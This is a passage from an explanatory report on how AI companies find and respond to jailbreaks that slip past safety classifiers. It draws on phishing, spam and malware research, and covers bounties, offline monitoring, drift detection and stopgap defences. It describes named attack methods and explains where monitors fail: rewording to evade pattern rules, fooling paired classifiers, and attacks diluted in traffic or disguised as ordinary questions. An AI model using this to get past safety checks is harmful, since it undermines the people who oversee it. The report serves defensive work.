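| About 7 h after detection | Browser warnings reach their full effect |
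| 12 h 26 min after detection | Last victim visits |

Just over 60% of the victims came before detection, in about the first 41% of the time between the first and last victim. The published jailbreak in the previous section showed the opposite pattern, with most of its successes late in the window. When most victims come early, ending the window slightly sooner prevents much less harm, and a defence has to arrive within hours to make a large difference.

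Release was also slow, taking nearly as long as detection even with no delay for labelling or training. One hour after detection, browser warnings had cut the attacks' success rate to 72% of its earlier level. The rate fell to 44% of that level after two hours but took seven hours to fall below about 10%. Warnings were slow either because the browser companies had not yet flagged a page or because an updated list had not yet reached users' browsers.

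The average of 21 hours from first to last victim does not show that campaigns had become longer since 2009, because a few long campaigns can raise an average and the two studies sampled different attacks.

Averages hid the worst campaigns, because the largest 10% of attacks accounted for 89% of the victims. One campaign ran for 259 days on a compromised website and drew more than 145,000 visits from recognised customers. Over that time, defenders reported 41 different addresses belonging to it. Someone who counted each address as a separate attack would have recorded dozens of detections without noticing that the same campaign was still running.

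Late detection still had some value because criminals had yet to use the passwords they stole. At least 7.4% of the recognised visitors suffered a fraudulent transaction, on average about five days after their visit. By following the logs, the company could secure accounts before criminals used them. The researchers report protecting tens of thousands of accounts during the study.

### Malware labels that improve with age

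Programs are harder to label than emails, because a quick read seldom reveals what a program does. In *Reviewer Integration and Performance Measurement for Malware Detection*, Miller, Kantchelian and colleagues (2015) studied how this affects a classifier. They used 1.1 million files from January 2012 to June 2014, taken from VirusTotal, a website that runs dozens of antivirus products on files that people submit.

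The antivirus products often changed their verdicts. Among files with more than one scan, 29.6% gained at least five detections between the first scan and the last, and only 0.25% lost that many. Early labels therefore erred mostly by marking malware as harmless, and a classifier trained on them learns to make the same mistake.

Miller and colleagues trained a new classifier every week and tested it on the next week's files. To grade it, they used mature labels, rescanning files with few detections at least eight months after data collection ended. They then varied when the classifier could learn the mature label of a training file, with the false positive rate fixed at 1%:

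| When the mature label became available for training | Malware detected |
|---|---|
| No special release, only the antivirus results known at the time | 76% |
| 4 weeks after the file first appeared | 80% |
| 1 week after the file first appeared | 84% |
| Immediately | 92% |

This experiment isolates the effect of label lag because retraining stayed weekly throughout. Cutting the delay from one week to none gained 8 percentage points, twice as much as cutting it from four weeks to one. The 80% and 84% figures are optimistic for a real system, since some malware stays unrecognised for much longer than four weeks. The researchers cite an earlier finding that antivirus products detected 66% of malware within a day and 93% within a month.

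Human reviewers can supply better labels sooner. In the study, the training system first labelled a file malicious if enough antivirus products flagged it or if the current classifier gave it a very high score. It then sent the highest-scoring of the remaining files to a reviewer and labelled the rest harmless. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, detection rose from 72% without reviewers to 77% with 10 reviews a day and 89% with 80.

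The researchers' method for choosing files detected 17 percentage points more malware than uncertainty sampling, a common method that picks the files closest to the classifier's threshold. The researchers' method did better because it concentrated on files that would otherwise have entered the training data with a false "harmless" label.

Eighty reviews a day covered about one in fifteen of the researchers' files, which numbered 1.1 million over two and a half years, or roughly 1,200 a day. Those files were only about 1% of VirusTotal's submissions, so reviewing the same proportion of its full traffic would require thousands of expert reviews a day.

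The reviewers were also simulated. Whenever the system requested a review, it received the mature label, which assumes that an expert could have known that day what the antivirus industry worked out months later. When the reviewers caught only 90% of malware and mislabeled 5% of harmless files as malware, detection fell from 89% to 82%, which was still 10 points higher than with no reviewers.

### Testing in order of time

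The same study exposed a flaw in how researchers tested malware classifiers. They commonly collected files, waited for the labels to settle, and used the settled labels for both training and testing. This meant a classifier learned from labels it would not yet have had in real use. At a false positive rate of 0.5%, Miller and colleagues measured 91% detection when the classifier was trained on settled labels and 72% when it was trained on the labels available at the time. The false negative rate was therefore 28%, about three times the 9% that the usual test suggested.

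In *TESSERACT*, Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues (2018) looked at the order of the examples themselves. They assembled 129,728 Android apps from 2014 to 2016, about 10% of them malicious, and ran two well-known malware classifiers on them. They measured performance with the F1 score, which combines the share of malicious apps that the classifier flags with the share of its flags that are correct, and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

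| Test | DREBIN | MaMaDroid |
|---|---|---|
| Training and test apps mixed at random | 0.91 | 0.83 |
| Training on 2014, testing on 2015 and 2016 | 0.58 | 0.32 |

Malware comes in families of similar programs, and a random split usually puts at least one member of each family into the training data. The classifier is then tested only on relatives of malware it has already seen. In a time-ordered test, where all the training data is older than the test data, some families are new to the classifier, as they would be in use. Jailbreaks also come in families, so a random split of a jailbreak collection would also hide a classifier's weakness on new families.

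A second problem arises when the harmful and harmless examples date from different periods, because a classifier can then score well by recognising the period. For example, an app that uses a newly introduced Android function must be recent, and if all the recent apps in the data are harmless, the classifier will treat that function as a sign of safety. When the researchers used mismatched periods, the two classifiers scored 0.77 and 0.65. A safety classifier trained on this year's jailbreaks and on ordinary conversations from three years ago could have the same problem.

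The proportion of malware also affects the scores. When Pendlebury and colleagues kept the time-ordered split but made 90% of the apps malicious in both training and testing, the scores rose to 0.94 and 0.96. Those scores are almost meaningless, because a program that flagged every app would score about 0.95 on the same test.

Time order affected measured detection less in the study by Miller and colleagues, who retrained their classifier weekly, than in the Android study. Retraining probably explains the difference, because the Android classifiers were trained once and then tested on two years of new apps. With mature training labels, weekly retraining kept the effect of drift small, and putting the files in time order lowered measured detection by only about one percentage point. When the classifier was retrained just as often but with the labels actually available each week, detection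 was 19 points lower than with mature labels.

The data and measures differ too much to compare the sizes of these effects exactly. *TESSERACT* (2024), an extended version of the Android work, reports that classifiers may not perform consistently over time even with retraining.

To test realistically how a safety classifier would have performed last year, a developer would choose a cutoff date and train the classifier only on requests from before that date, using only the labels that staff had by then. The developer would then test the classifier on later requests, with a realistic share of harmful ones, and grade it with the best labels available now. This requires a record of when each label was added or changed, which a company cannot reconstruct if it stores only the latest label.

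### Slowing the next attack

Shortening the exposure window helps little if the attacker immediately finds another way in. In their 2011 paper on the Facebook Immune System, Facebook's defence against abuse, Stein and colleagues described a cycle of attack, detection, response and adaptation. They argued that defenders should slow the attacker's adaptation as well as speed up their own response.

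A simple model shows why. Suppose the defender blocks each attack *W* days after its first use and the attacker then needs *A* days to find another. The attacker has a working attack for this share of the time:

*W* ÷ (*W* + *A*).

With a 21-day window and 7 days to adapt, the attacker has a working attack 75% of the time. Halving the window or doubling the time the attacker needs to adapt reduces this to 60%. The model assumes one attacker using one attack at a time. If many people search independently, at least one of them will nearly always have a working attack, although each may still have one less often.

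Spammers adapted quickly because they could easily test their messages. Goodman and his co-authors describe how spammers opened Hotmail accounts and sent themselves messages until one got through. Some kept checking those accounts while sending spam in bulk, and changed their methods when messages stopped arriving.

Spammers also exploited the update schedule. Most blacklists of sending addresses were updated hourly, so some spammers bought enough bandwidth to send tens of millions of messages from one address before the next update, then switched to another address. Even hourly updates, which would be very fast for a safety classifier, were too slow to stop them.

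Combining different kinds of filter can make testing harder. Email providers used learned filters alongside matching systems, which compare new messages with known spam. A spammer who found a message that got past the learned filter could not send it unchanged to millions of people, because the matching system would soon detect the copies. Each copy had to differ from the others and still get past the learned filter.

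Fawcett also suggests concealing which techniques a defender uses, and even deceiving the adversary. For AI companies, this would mean telling legitimate users less too. When Anthropic tells users that its classifiers have sent a request to a less capable model, the notice explains why the answer may be worse, but it also lets anyone testing a jailbreak know that the attempt failed.

### Where jailbreaks differ

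Spam annoys its recipients, and Hotmail could ask them for labels. Someone who succeeds with a jailbreak got what they wanted and has no reason to report it, and often nobody else sees the conversation. Even spam recipients are unreliable reporters. Cormack expected real users to miss many errors and report others late, and open reporting lets attackers submit false labels.

Labelling random conversations would find few missed attacks, because harmful requests are much rarer than spam. In 2007, up to 80% of email was spam, so 100,000 labelled messages with that mix would contain up to 80,000 examples of spam. If one request in a thousand to an AI model is harmful, 100,000 labelled requests would contain about 100 harmful ones. A classifier with a 5% false negative rate would already block about 95 of these, so the labelling would find only about five missed attacks, and perhaps none of the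 new kind.

Malware researchers also benefited from dozens of antivirus companies examining the same files. The companies' combined verdicts improved over the following months without any effort from the researchers. But a jailbreak conversation usually stays with one company, so if that company's staff and systems miss the attack, waiting eight months will not produce a better label.

Text can also be hard to label. Miller and colleagues contrast malware, which requires expert analysis, with text, which people can label by reading it. A jailbreak is text, but it may take a chemist to decide whether an answer about chemistry gives real help to someone building a weapon. The results on expert review may therefore be a better guide to the cost of such labels than the results from Hotmail's volunteers.

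AI companies also have less opportunity to limit the harm afterwards. A bank can freeze an account days after a customer gives away a password, but an AI company cannot take back instructions a user has already read. It can still suspend the user, which matters most when the user's project needs many answers over several weeks.

Some jailbreaks resemble spam. An attacker who automates hundreds of rewordings of one request produces a burst of similar messages, which a matching system might recognise even if the classifier misses each one. A public jailbreak produces many near-copies across different accounts. The methods that worked on bulk email offer little help in finding a person who writes a new jailbreak by hand and uses it sparingly, because that person leaves neither pattern.

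## Finding the attacks a classifier misses

People rarely report their own successful jailbreaks, so an AI company has to look for attacks itself. In May 2025, Anthropic said it used red teams, a bug bounty, threat-intelligence vendors and offline monitoring. It had also run a public challenge. These methods differ in how soon they can reveal an attack and which attacks they tend to miss.

### People who look for attacks

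An internal red team can attack a classifier before its release. If the company fixes what the team finds, those attacks never have an exposure window. But the team is small, and members who know what went into the training data may keep trying variations on it.

A bug bounty pays outsiders to report attacks. Anthropic offered $1,500 to $26,000 for universal jailbreaks, which are attacks that work on most questions in a field. The field here was chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Rewards rose with the range of questions a jailbreak worked on and the quality of the answers. If a good jailbreak takes a skilled person 50 hours, the rewards work out to between $30 and $520 an hour.

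A bounty can also start before a classifier is released. Anthropic's *Testing our safety defenses with a new bug bounty program* (2025) describes an invitation-only bounty on classifiers the company had not yet deployed. Participants then moved to a new bounty for Claude Opus 4.

The rules of a bounty affect what people report. In the earlier bounty described in *Constitutional Classifiers*, a jailbreak counted as universal only if it produced detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. A researcher whose jailbreak works on six questions has a reason to keep improving it instead of reporting it, which lengthens the discovery lag. Such rules also bring in few reports of narrow attacks.

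Public challenges bring in many attacks at once. Anthropic's challenge asked participants to get answers to eight questions about chemical weapons. According to HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test*, 339 people took part and four teams shared $55,000. One team used a single universal jailbreak, another used a borderline-universal one, and two needed several separate jailbreaks. Companies still use this approach for newer models. Kahn (2026), in *AI security company Gray Swan relaunches its red teaming contest*, reports $300,000 in prizes for jailbreaking models from leading AI companies. However, companies need another way to learn about attacks invented after a challenge closes.

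Anthropic's threat-intelligence vendors watch public forums and black markets for universal jailbreaks and for leaked access keys to accounts exempt from the classifiers. They can learn of a jailbreak only after somebody posts or sells it. *Do Anything Now* found that prompts can take weeks to spread from Reddit or Discord to websites, so a vendor who watched only websites would often learn of them late.

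The vendors also help check whether the bounty pays enough. If universal jailbreaks sell for more on the black market than Anthropic offers, people who find them have less reason to report them.

Customers report problems without being paid, but their complaints are better evidence of false positives than of missed attacks, because they have more reason to report a wrongly blocked request than a wrongly allowed one. A business whose own users misuse its product may be an exception. Anthropic also accepts reports of jailbreaks seen on public forums, and after restoring access to Fable 5 it opened a HackerOne programme for jailbreaks that unlock cyberattack skills.

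Developers can miss attacks that are kept private. Anthropic thought it unlikely that an attacker would find a highly effective universal jailbreak well before bounty hunters, red teamers and people who post jailbreaks publicly. Zero-day attacks on software give some reason to doubt this. Those that Bilge and Dumitras studied typically stayed hidden for months, even though many researchers were looking for software flaws.

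### Searching traffic that got through

Offline monitoring can find attackers who would never report anything. A real-time classifier has to score text while the user waits and use little enough computing to run on all traffic. Anthropic points out that offline classifiers can outperform real-time ones because they do not have the same limits on delay and computing. A company can therefore use a larger, slower model offline, but the user has already read the answer by the time the classifier flags it.

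A larger classifier may miss the same attacks as a smaller one if both learned from the same examples. *Online Shift Detection and Conformal Adaptation for Deployed Safety Classifiers* (Leong, 2026) tested whether disagreement between classifiers could reveal attacks made with GCG, an automated method that adds text chosen to fool a particular model. After the attack, DeBERTa, a small classifier, scored 49 of 100 harmful prompts as safe.

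Leong flagged a prompt when two classifiers' scores differed by more than they did on 95% of unattacked prompts. Comparing DeBERTa with Llama Guard 3, a larger classifier from Meta, flagged 37 of the 49. Comparing DeBERTa with another small classifier flagged 46. With random strings of the same length instead, the Llama Guard comparison flagged only 6 of 49, so the disagreement was not just a reaction to gibberish.

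This threshold is too loose to use alone on a large service, because by design it also flags 5% of unattacked prompts. An attacker who has copies of both classifiers can try to fool both. Leong fooled two related versions of DeBERTa at once on 6 of the 13 prompts that both had originally scored as unsafe. An AI company therefore has a reason to keep its offline classifiers private.

Bounties can test offline monitoring. Anthropic planned to run its monitoring classifiers on bounty participants' traffic to see how well they identified people who were getting past the defences. The company knows from the participants' reports which attacks succeeded, so it can count how many the classifiers missed.

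### From a report to training examples

Suppose a researcher reports a role-play prompt that got an AI model to explain how to make a nerve agent. Staff have to confirm that the prompt works before anyone can train a classifier on it. Anthropic's bounty for ordinary security flaws pays nothing for a report without enough detail to reproduce the problem. The same rule makes sense for jailbreaks, particularly because a model can answer the same prompt differently each time.

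Staff also have to check where the answer came from and whether it would help anyone do harm. SecurityWeek reported that Anthropic examined a researcher's examples of a supposed Fable 5 jailbreak and concluded that some of the outputs had not come from Fable 5 and that the rest contained only general information from public sources. The company also reviewed recent usage and found no evidence that anyone had bypassed its safeguards to obtain dangerous content.

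Staff can judge an answer by comparing it with what an unguarded model would say. In one of Anthropic's test sets, an attack qualified if the answer contained at least half the details in an unguarded model's answer. Staff can also try the same task on other companies' models. When Anthropic investigated the June bypass of Fable 5, it found that at least eight other models, including GPT-5.5 and Kimi K2.7, could produce the same demonstration. Anthropic (2026) called the behaviour a borderline case because it was routine defensive work that its safeguards block out of caution. The label for such an example should record why the company blocks it, since the company may later decide to allow it.

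Next, staff test the role-play and the question about nerve agents separately. They try the role-play with other harmful questions to see how widely it works, and they ask the original question without the role-play. If the model answers the plain question, the problem is not a jailbreak.

Finally, staff remove duplicates. If the researcher sent 200 attempts that differ by a few words, keeping them all would teach the classifier one person's phrasing and could put near-copies in both the training and test data. Staff can keep one copy of each distinct version, with its date, the model's answer and the rule it breaks.

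Piet and colleagues discarded most of the prompts when they cleaned up a jailbreak dataset. They started with 3,219 prompts labelled as jailbreaks from the collection behind *Do Anything Now*, and 2,674 remained after they removed duplicates. They then used keyword searches to remove 1,036 role-plays written for one purpose. They checked the rest by hand, including 318 found by searching for phrases common in universal jailbreaks, and confirmed 900 universal jailbreaks, about a third of the de-duplicated prompts. The discarded prompts included harmful questions with no jailbreak, harmless text and instructions meant for human readers.

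Some of the supposedly harmless data was mislabelled too. Piet and colleagues had meant to use prompts from WildChat as harmless examples. They ran the prompts through an AI model, read the roughly 1,200 that produced a toxic answer, and found 54 jailbreaks.

### How red-team data differs from live traffic

Almost every prompt in a red-team collection is an attack, whereas perhaps one in a thousand prompts on a live service is harmful. The collection therefore cannot show how often a classifier blocks harmless requests. To measure that, the company has to add harmless examples from elsewhere, ideally from the same period as the attacks.

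Red-team data also comes from few people. HackerOne counted more than 300,000 chats in Anthropic's challenge, an average of nearly 900 per participant, all aimed at the same eight questions. Anthropic warns that some questions are easier to jailbreak than others, so results on one set may not apply to the questions a real attacker would ask.

The challenge was in some ways easier than a real attack. An automated grader gave participants feedback on their progress, and they needed at least 40 rounds of it on the sixth question. A real attacker who is not an expert may be unable to tell a correct answer from a wrong one. Even with the grader's feedback, the four winners needed an estimated 50 hours on average.

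Other differences make the challenge's results too reassuring. Participants usually moved on as soon as an answer passed, whereas someone with a real use for the answer would have kept going. On the fifth question, where a pass required 5 points, successful jailbreaks averaged 5.1 and an unguarded model averaged 8.6. Anthropic's deployed classifiers were also smaller than those in the challenge and had a lower target for false positives, both of which could let more attacks through.

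For these reasons, the share of successful attacks in a challenge is a poor estimate of the false negative rate on live traffic. The attacks are still useful training examples.

### Testing what a prompt does

Piet and colleagues developed a method called Active Monitoring that judges a suspicious prompt by its effect on an AI model rather than by its wording. Attackers can rewrite a jailbreak in many ways, but it still has to make a model answer questions that the model would otherwise refuse.

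The method starts with conversations in which an automated moderation tool has flagged the answer as harmful. A language model splits the user's prompt into the harmful question and the text around it, which may be a jailbreak. The system then puts each of ten other harmful questions into that text and sends the result to a small AI model. The ten questions cover ten kinds of harm, such as violence and self-harm. If the answers contain at least five of these kinds of harm, the system classifies the text as a jailbreak.

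Counting kinds of harm matters because some long prompts make a model ignore the new question and repeat its original answer. All ten answers would then be harmful, but they would contain the same kind of harm, so the prompt would score only 1.

At a false positive rate of 1%, Active Monitoring caught 95.9% of the jailbreaks that produced a harmful answer and 81.5% of all jailbreak attempts. Much of the difference comes from attempts that failed, which matter less. Other attempts used a working jailbreak to ask something fairly harmless, so the moderation tool did not flag the answer.

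Piet and colleagues also tried two kinds of attack that did not appear in their data, GCG and AutoDAN, another automated method. They compared Active Monitoring with a detector updated by self-training, which means retraining a classifier on labels that its previous version produced. The detection rates below cover only the prompts that led to harmful answers:

| Attack | Prompts tested | Led to harmful answers | Caught by Active Monitoring | Caught by self-trained detector |
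|---|---|---|---|---|
| AutoDAN | 1,600 | 77% | 51% | 10% |
| GCG | 1,200 | 74% | 79% | 14% |

The self-trained detector had done better on the familiar jailbreaks in the main data, but it missed most of these attacks. Active Monitoring also missed many, mainly because the language model struggled to separate the question from a nonsensical string.

A discovery tool does not have to catch every use of an attack. If it had an independent 51% chance of catching each successful use, it would catch at least one of five uses 97% of the time. In practice the chances are not independent, since a jailbreak that makes the splitting step fail once will probably do so again.

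False alarms limit how a company can use the results. A false positive rate of 1% means thousands of false alarms a day on a large service. Some come from innocent answers that contain words such as "wound" or "abuse". Others come from harmful requests that the small model answers without a jailbreak because its own safety training is weak. Piet and colleagues suggest using the method to flag possible new attacks for human analysts, and doubt that it is accurate enough to label training data automatically.

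### Alarms that need no labels

Other methods look for change in the traffic without deciding whether any particular prompt is harmful. A simple version measures how far a prompt is from known data. The company converts each prompt into a list of numbers *z*, often taken from an AI model's internal activations, and calculates

distance = (*z* − *μ*)ᵀ *Σ*⁻¹ (*z* − *μ*),

where *μ* is the average of the known prompts and *Σ* describes how they vary. A difference counts for less in a direction in which the known prompts already vary a lot. A large distance means that the prompt is unusual, but plenty of harmless prompts are unusual too.

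Comparing batches of prompts can reveal changes too small to see in a single prompt. *Adaptive and interpretable two-sample test as a batch-level tool for AI safety* (2026) describes a test that compares a model's activations on a batch of incoming prompts with its activations on a reference set that contains no attacks. The test detected jailbreaks significantly better than standard tests of the same kind. It also identifies which features of the activations differ, so an analyst knows where to start investigating. An attack-free reference set is hard to obtain, though. If the set comes from real traffic, it may contain undiscovered attacks, as WildChat did, and the test will treat those attacks as normal.

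Leong monitored the scores that a safety classifier gives to prompts. The monitor compares the most recent scores with a fixed reference set by calculating

*D* = the largest value of |*F*recent(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*)| over all scores *x*,

where *F*(*x*) is the share of scores at or below *x*. If 98% of the reference scores are at or below 0.5 but only 70% of recent ones are, *D* is at least 0.28. The monitor raises an alarm when *D* passes a threshold.

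Leong ran 800 tests with four classifiers and five kinds of change, including paraphrased requests, public jailbreaks and GCG attacks. In 86.8% of the tests, the monitor raised an alarm after the change and raised no alarm on a matching stream without the change. With a window of 100 prompts, the average delay was 39.7 prompts, but it depended heavily on the combination of classifier and attack. For Llama Guard, the delay averaged about 28 prompts for GCG attacks and 94 for requests in Singlish, a form of English spoken in Singapore.

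These tests were far easier than live traffic. Each stream switched abruptly from harmless prompts to the new kind, and most of the new prompts were harmful. On a real service, a new attack is mixed into a great deal of ordinary traffic. If it makes up a share *m* of the requests and the rest stay the same, the recent distribution is

*F*recent(*x*) = (1 − *m*) × *F*reference(*x*) + *m* × *F*attack(*x*).

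The difference from the reference is then *m* × |*F*attack(*x*) − *F*reference(*x*)|, which cannot exceed *m*. Apart from chance variation, an attack that makes up one request in a thousand can raise *D* by at most 0.001, however strange its prompts are, which is well below 0.187, one of Leong's thresholds.

Leong's simulations fit this calculation. With a window of 100, the monitor detected 80% of changes only when the new kind of prompt made up about 20% of traffic. Methods that add up small differences over time could detect a share of 4%, but they took more than 900 prompts. Even 4% is 40 times the share in the one-in-a-thousand example.

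A window of roughly two million prompts would reduce chance variation enough to detect a difference of 0.001 in *D*. But ordinary changes in traffic, such as students returning after a holiday, could easily affect more than one request in a thousand. When Leong moved the monitor from one source of harmless prompts to a mixture that included creative writing and code, the false alarm rate rose from 4.3% to 23.4%. Resetting the threshold on representative traffic lowered the rate to 2.6%.

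A company can reduce the dilution by monitoring only traffic that already looks like an attack. *Detecting Unseen Jailbreak Sources* assumes a stream of attack prompts and asks whether any known attack method could have produced them. It uses conformal detection, which ranks a new prompt's distance among the distances of known examples. For each known method, the detector calculates

*p* = (1 + number of known examples at least as far away as the new prompt) ÷ (1 + number of known examples).

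If 4 of 99 known examples are at least as far away, *p* is 5 ÷ 100, or 0.05. A low *p* is evidence that the prompt did not come from that method. The detector averages this evidence over the last ten prompts and raises an alarm only if every known method remains a poor match for three steps in a row. Requiring a poor match with every method prevents most alarms when an attacker switches between known methods.

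The researchers tested eleven attack methods by withholding each in turn from the detector. The detector caught 45.8% of the switches to a withheld method. A version that accumulated evidence over the whole stream caught 64.8%, and neither version raised a false alarm on any of 1,835 streams from a single known method. Detection depended almost entirely on how far the withheld method was from the nearest known method, with a correlation of 0.98. A new attack that is close to a known one on this measure will probably not raise an alarm, even if the classifier fails to block it.

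### When a new harm looks ordinary

All these alarms depend on the requests or the classifier's scores looking different. They monitor the mix of requests, *p(x)*, but not which requests count as harmful, *p(y | x)*. Requests meant for distillation, for example, can be ordinary mathematics questions. They are close to known harmless data, the classifier gives them low scores, and a batch containing a few of them looks normal. Active Monitoring would not help either, because a correct answer to a mathematics question contains nothing for a moderation tool to flag.

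Leong tested a related case with 22 GCG prompts that DeBERTa scored as safe. A monitor based on DeBERTa's scores detected them in 2 of 40 runs. A monitor based on Llama Guard's scores detected them in 14 of 40, because the strings that GCG added raised the danger scores Llama Guard gave the prompts. An attack written as an ordinary mathematics question contains no such string, so a different classifier may miss it too.

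The same problem could arise with weapons. Anthropic thought an attacker was unlikely to get substantial help by asking only about seemingly harmless topics, because it had designed its classifiers to block such attempts. If the classifiers did miss some, alarms based on their scores would probably miss them too.

Finding such a harm may require looking at an account's activity over time. A single mathematics question is no sign of harm, but an account that sends 100,000 of them in a week might be collecting training data. It might also belong to a company that sells homework software, so someone still has to find out how the account uses the answers.

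## Limiting harm before a retrained classifier is ready

Once staff have confirmed a new attack, the company has to decide whether it can wait for the next retraining round or needs a stopgap. Most stopgaps also block harmless requests, so the company has to weigh that against the harm the attack could do in the meantime.

### Deciding how urgent an attack is

The five levels of Anthropic's draft severity scale for cyber jailbreaks are informational (0), low (1), medium (2), high (3) and critical (4). Staff score each jailbreak on four axes:

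| Axis | Low score | High score |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Existing tools can already do the same thing | The jailbreak speeds up even expert hackers |
| Breadth | It works on a single software flaw | It works on many targets or types of attack |
| Ease of weaponization | It takes skilled prompting and many retries | It works on the first or second try |
| Discoverability | It takes months of specialist work to find, or a trusted reporter is keeping it secret | It is already public |

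The scores add up to a provisional level, which staff can raise but not lower. They might raise it if the jailbreak has already revealed a serious flaw in widely used software, or if no quick fix exists. A jailbreak with no capability gain gets level 0, however public it is.

Ease of weaponization and discoverability affect how soon a jailbreak becomes dangerous, but jailbreaks with the same total score can differ on both. Suppose each axis runs from 0 to 4. A jailbreak that scores 4, 4, 1 and 0, in the order of the table, has the same total as one that scores 2, 2, 2 and 3. The first could do more damage, but it is hard to use and only a trusted researcher knows about it. The second is weaker, but attackers could already be using it. A company should check these two scores separately before deciding how fast to act. It should also rescore a jailbreak that leaks, because a single forum post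 can raise discoverability from 0 to 4.

In its 2025 report on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons, Anthropic said its response to a jailbreak would depend partly on the resources required and the effect on legitimate users. If a company can block a medium-severity jailbreak with a rule that affects almost no legitimate users, it has little reason to wait.

For the most severe jailbreaks, such as one that attackers are using to cripple power grids, Anthropic has promised to start deploying preliminary measures as soon as it confirms the severity. It is also setting up a team to monitor the main reporting channels around the clock. It has not given a timetable for less severe jailbreaks.

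### How long a stopgap has to last

Anthropic's 2025 response plan has two tiers, with an estimated 1 to 10 days for adjusting a classifier and weeks to months for a new defence.

To test the faster tier, Anthropic split about 16,000 red-team prompts by date. It trained a classifier on machine-written variations of the earlier prompts, and the success rate of the later ones fell from 11% to 0.53%. Both groups came from the same red-teaming programme, so the later attacks may have resembled the earlier ones more than a new attack would. The new classifier also blocked more harmless material, raising false positives on a set of advanced biology questions from 17.9% to 21.5%.

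Sangfor, a Chinese security company, has reported faster fixes. Ming, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Yesterday's Shield, Today's Spear*, describe an automated system that has updated its classifier since April 2026. A typical update takes about 16 hours:

| Step | Time |
|---|---|
| Staff confirm the problem and prepare examples | 2 hours |
| The system writes training data | 5 hours |
| The system checks and selects the data | 3 hours |
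| Training | 6 hours |

Some updates need another eight hours of training. Staff previously took 40 to 90 hours per threat. In two months, the system handled 14 of 15 new threats on its own. The exception was an attack in a language for which the system could not write good training data.

These times exclude discovery lag and any wait for release review. Sangfor's classifier also has only 1.7 billion parameters, so a larger one could take longer to train.

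*Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) reports that OpenAI can update the written policy that one of its internal classifiers follows in less time than it would take to retrain a classifier, but gives no figure in hours or days.

A stopgap may therefore have to last for a day or for months. The table compares the main options. The times are rough estimates that assume any necessary system already exists. The exception is the time for withdrawal, which comes from a case in June 2026 that took Anthropic less than five hours.

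| Stopgap | Time to start | Attacks it can stop | Harmless requests blocked |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lower threshold | Minutes to hours | Those that already score fairly high | More across all traffic |
| Pattern rule | Hours | Copies with the same wording | Few, if the wording is distinctive |
| Stored examples | Hours | Copies and close variants | Some |
| Edited policy | Hours | Those that the new rule describes | Depends on the rule |
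| Account suspension | Minutes, once staff know the account | Those from that account | All from a wrongly suspended user |
| Restricted access | Hours to days | Those from people without approval | All from people without approval |
| Withdrawal | Hours | All attacks on that model | All |

### Thresholds and pattern rules

Lowering a threshold requires no new data. If *h* is the harmful share of traffic, the cost is

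extra harmless requests blocked per million = 1,000,000 × (1 − *h*) × (new false positive rate − old false positive rate).

Suppose one request in a thousand is harmful and a lower threshold raises the false positive rate from 0.1% to 0.6%. Both rates are realistic: Chang, Chu and colleagues (2026), in *GuardrailAgent*, measured rates from 0.1% to 2.2% for four systems that screen for jailbreaks. Suppose also that 200 of the million requests use the new attack, and that the share of them blocked rises from 10% to 40%:

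| | Old threshold | Lower threshold | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless requests blocked | 999 | 5,994 | 4,995 |
| Uses of the new attack blocked | 20 | 80 | 60 |

The company blocks about 83 more harmless requests for each additional attack it stops, and 120 of the 200 attacks still get through. On a service with a million requests a day, this would block about 50,000 more harmless requests over ten days. That might be worth it to stop people from getting help with a nerve agent, but hardly to stop a jailbreak that reveals nothing new.

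The company can block fewer harmless requests by lowering the threshold only where the attack appears. If the attack appears in a single product with 2% of the harmless traffic, the lower threshold blocks only about 100 extra harmless requests a day. Attackers who notice can move to another product, though.

A pattern rule blocks text that contains specific wording, such as a distinctive sentence from a jailbreak template. Anthropic's 2025 report lists this kind of filtering among the defences the company might add. Staff can write a rule quickly and run it over stored traffic to count how many harmless requests it would have blocked.

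Pattern rules work best on public jailbreaks that people copy and paste. An attacker can evade them by changing a few words, much as spammers once put full stops inside "viagra". A rule can also block harmless uses of the same words, such as a journalist asking about a jailbreak in the news.

### Stored examples

A more flexible approach is to keep a store of known attacks and compare each new request with it. Developers can add new attacks to the store without retraining the classifier.

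Chang and colleagues' GuardrailAgent first searches its store of known jailbreaks for ones that resemble the request. If it finds no close match, a language model compares the request with summaries of known attack methods. A separate check screens the AI model's answer. When that check catches an attack that the earlier steps missed, the system adds the prompt to its store.

The request check detected 3.3% of attacks when its store was empty and 80% after the system had processed about 90 attack prompts. It learned fastest on attacks built from fixed templates, where a few examples were often enough to catch nearly all of them. It did much worse on TAP and PAIR, two methods that use an AI model to keep rewriting the prompt, because the resulting prompts vary more.

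The full system wrongly blocked 1.6% of 1,000 harmless prompts. It took 6.8 seconds to check a request and another 3.6 seconds to check an answer. Calls to an outside AI service caused most of the delay, so a company that runs its own models might cut it considerably. The system cost $6,000 to $9,000 per million queries.

Stored examples can also help the AI model itself refuse. Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Scalable Defense against In-the-wild Jailbreaking Attacks with Safety Context Retrieval*, paired stored attacks with refusals and put the few most similar pairs in front of each user's request. They tested this on three small open models, adding 100 examples of each new attack to a store of 50,000 ordinary harmful requests. The average success rate fell from 53.4% to 20.4% for one attack, Skeleton Key, and from 58.3% to 9.7% for another, ReNeLLM. With four examples per request,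 a standard set of test questions took about two-thirds longer to run.

Ming and colleagues object that a store cannot contain an attack nobody has encountered, and that stored examples generalise weakly to variants. The first objection matters little for a stopgap, because staff already have examples of the attack. The second is more serious, and the results for TAP and PAIR support it. But when Chang and colleagues reworded jailbreaks to evade the similarity search, more of them got past the search, yet the overall detection rate for requests did not fall. The summaries of attack methods seem to have compensated for the missed matches.

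Adding text to a classifier's input can also cause new mistakes. *RAG Makes Guardrails Brittle?* (2025) found that even one harmless, irrelevant document made the verdicts of five safety classifiers significantly less reliable. A store that returns the nearest examples will often return irrelevant ones for ordinary requests, so a company should test the store on harmless traffic as well as the attack.

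### Classifiers that read a written policy

An ordinary classifier learns its labellers' rules only from labelled examples. In October 2025, OpenAI released gpt-oss-safeguard, two models that anyone can download. Each takes a written policy and the text to be judged, and reasons about whether the text breaks the policy. A developer changes what the classifier blocks by editing the policy.

This is most useful for a new kind of harm or a change of policy, because staff can write a rule before they have enough examples to train a classifier. It may help less when users disguise requests for a familiar harm. The policy already forbids those requests, so editing it helps only if describing the disguise makes the classifier recognise them.

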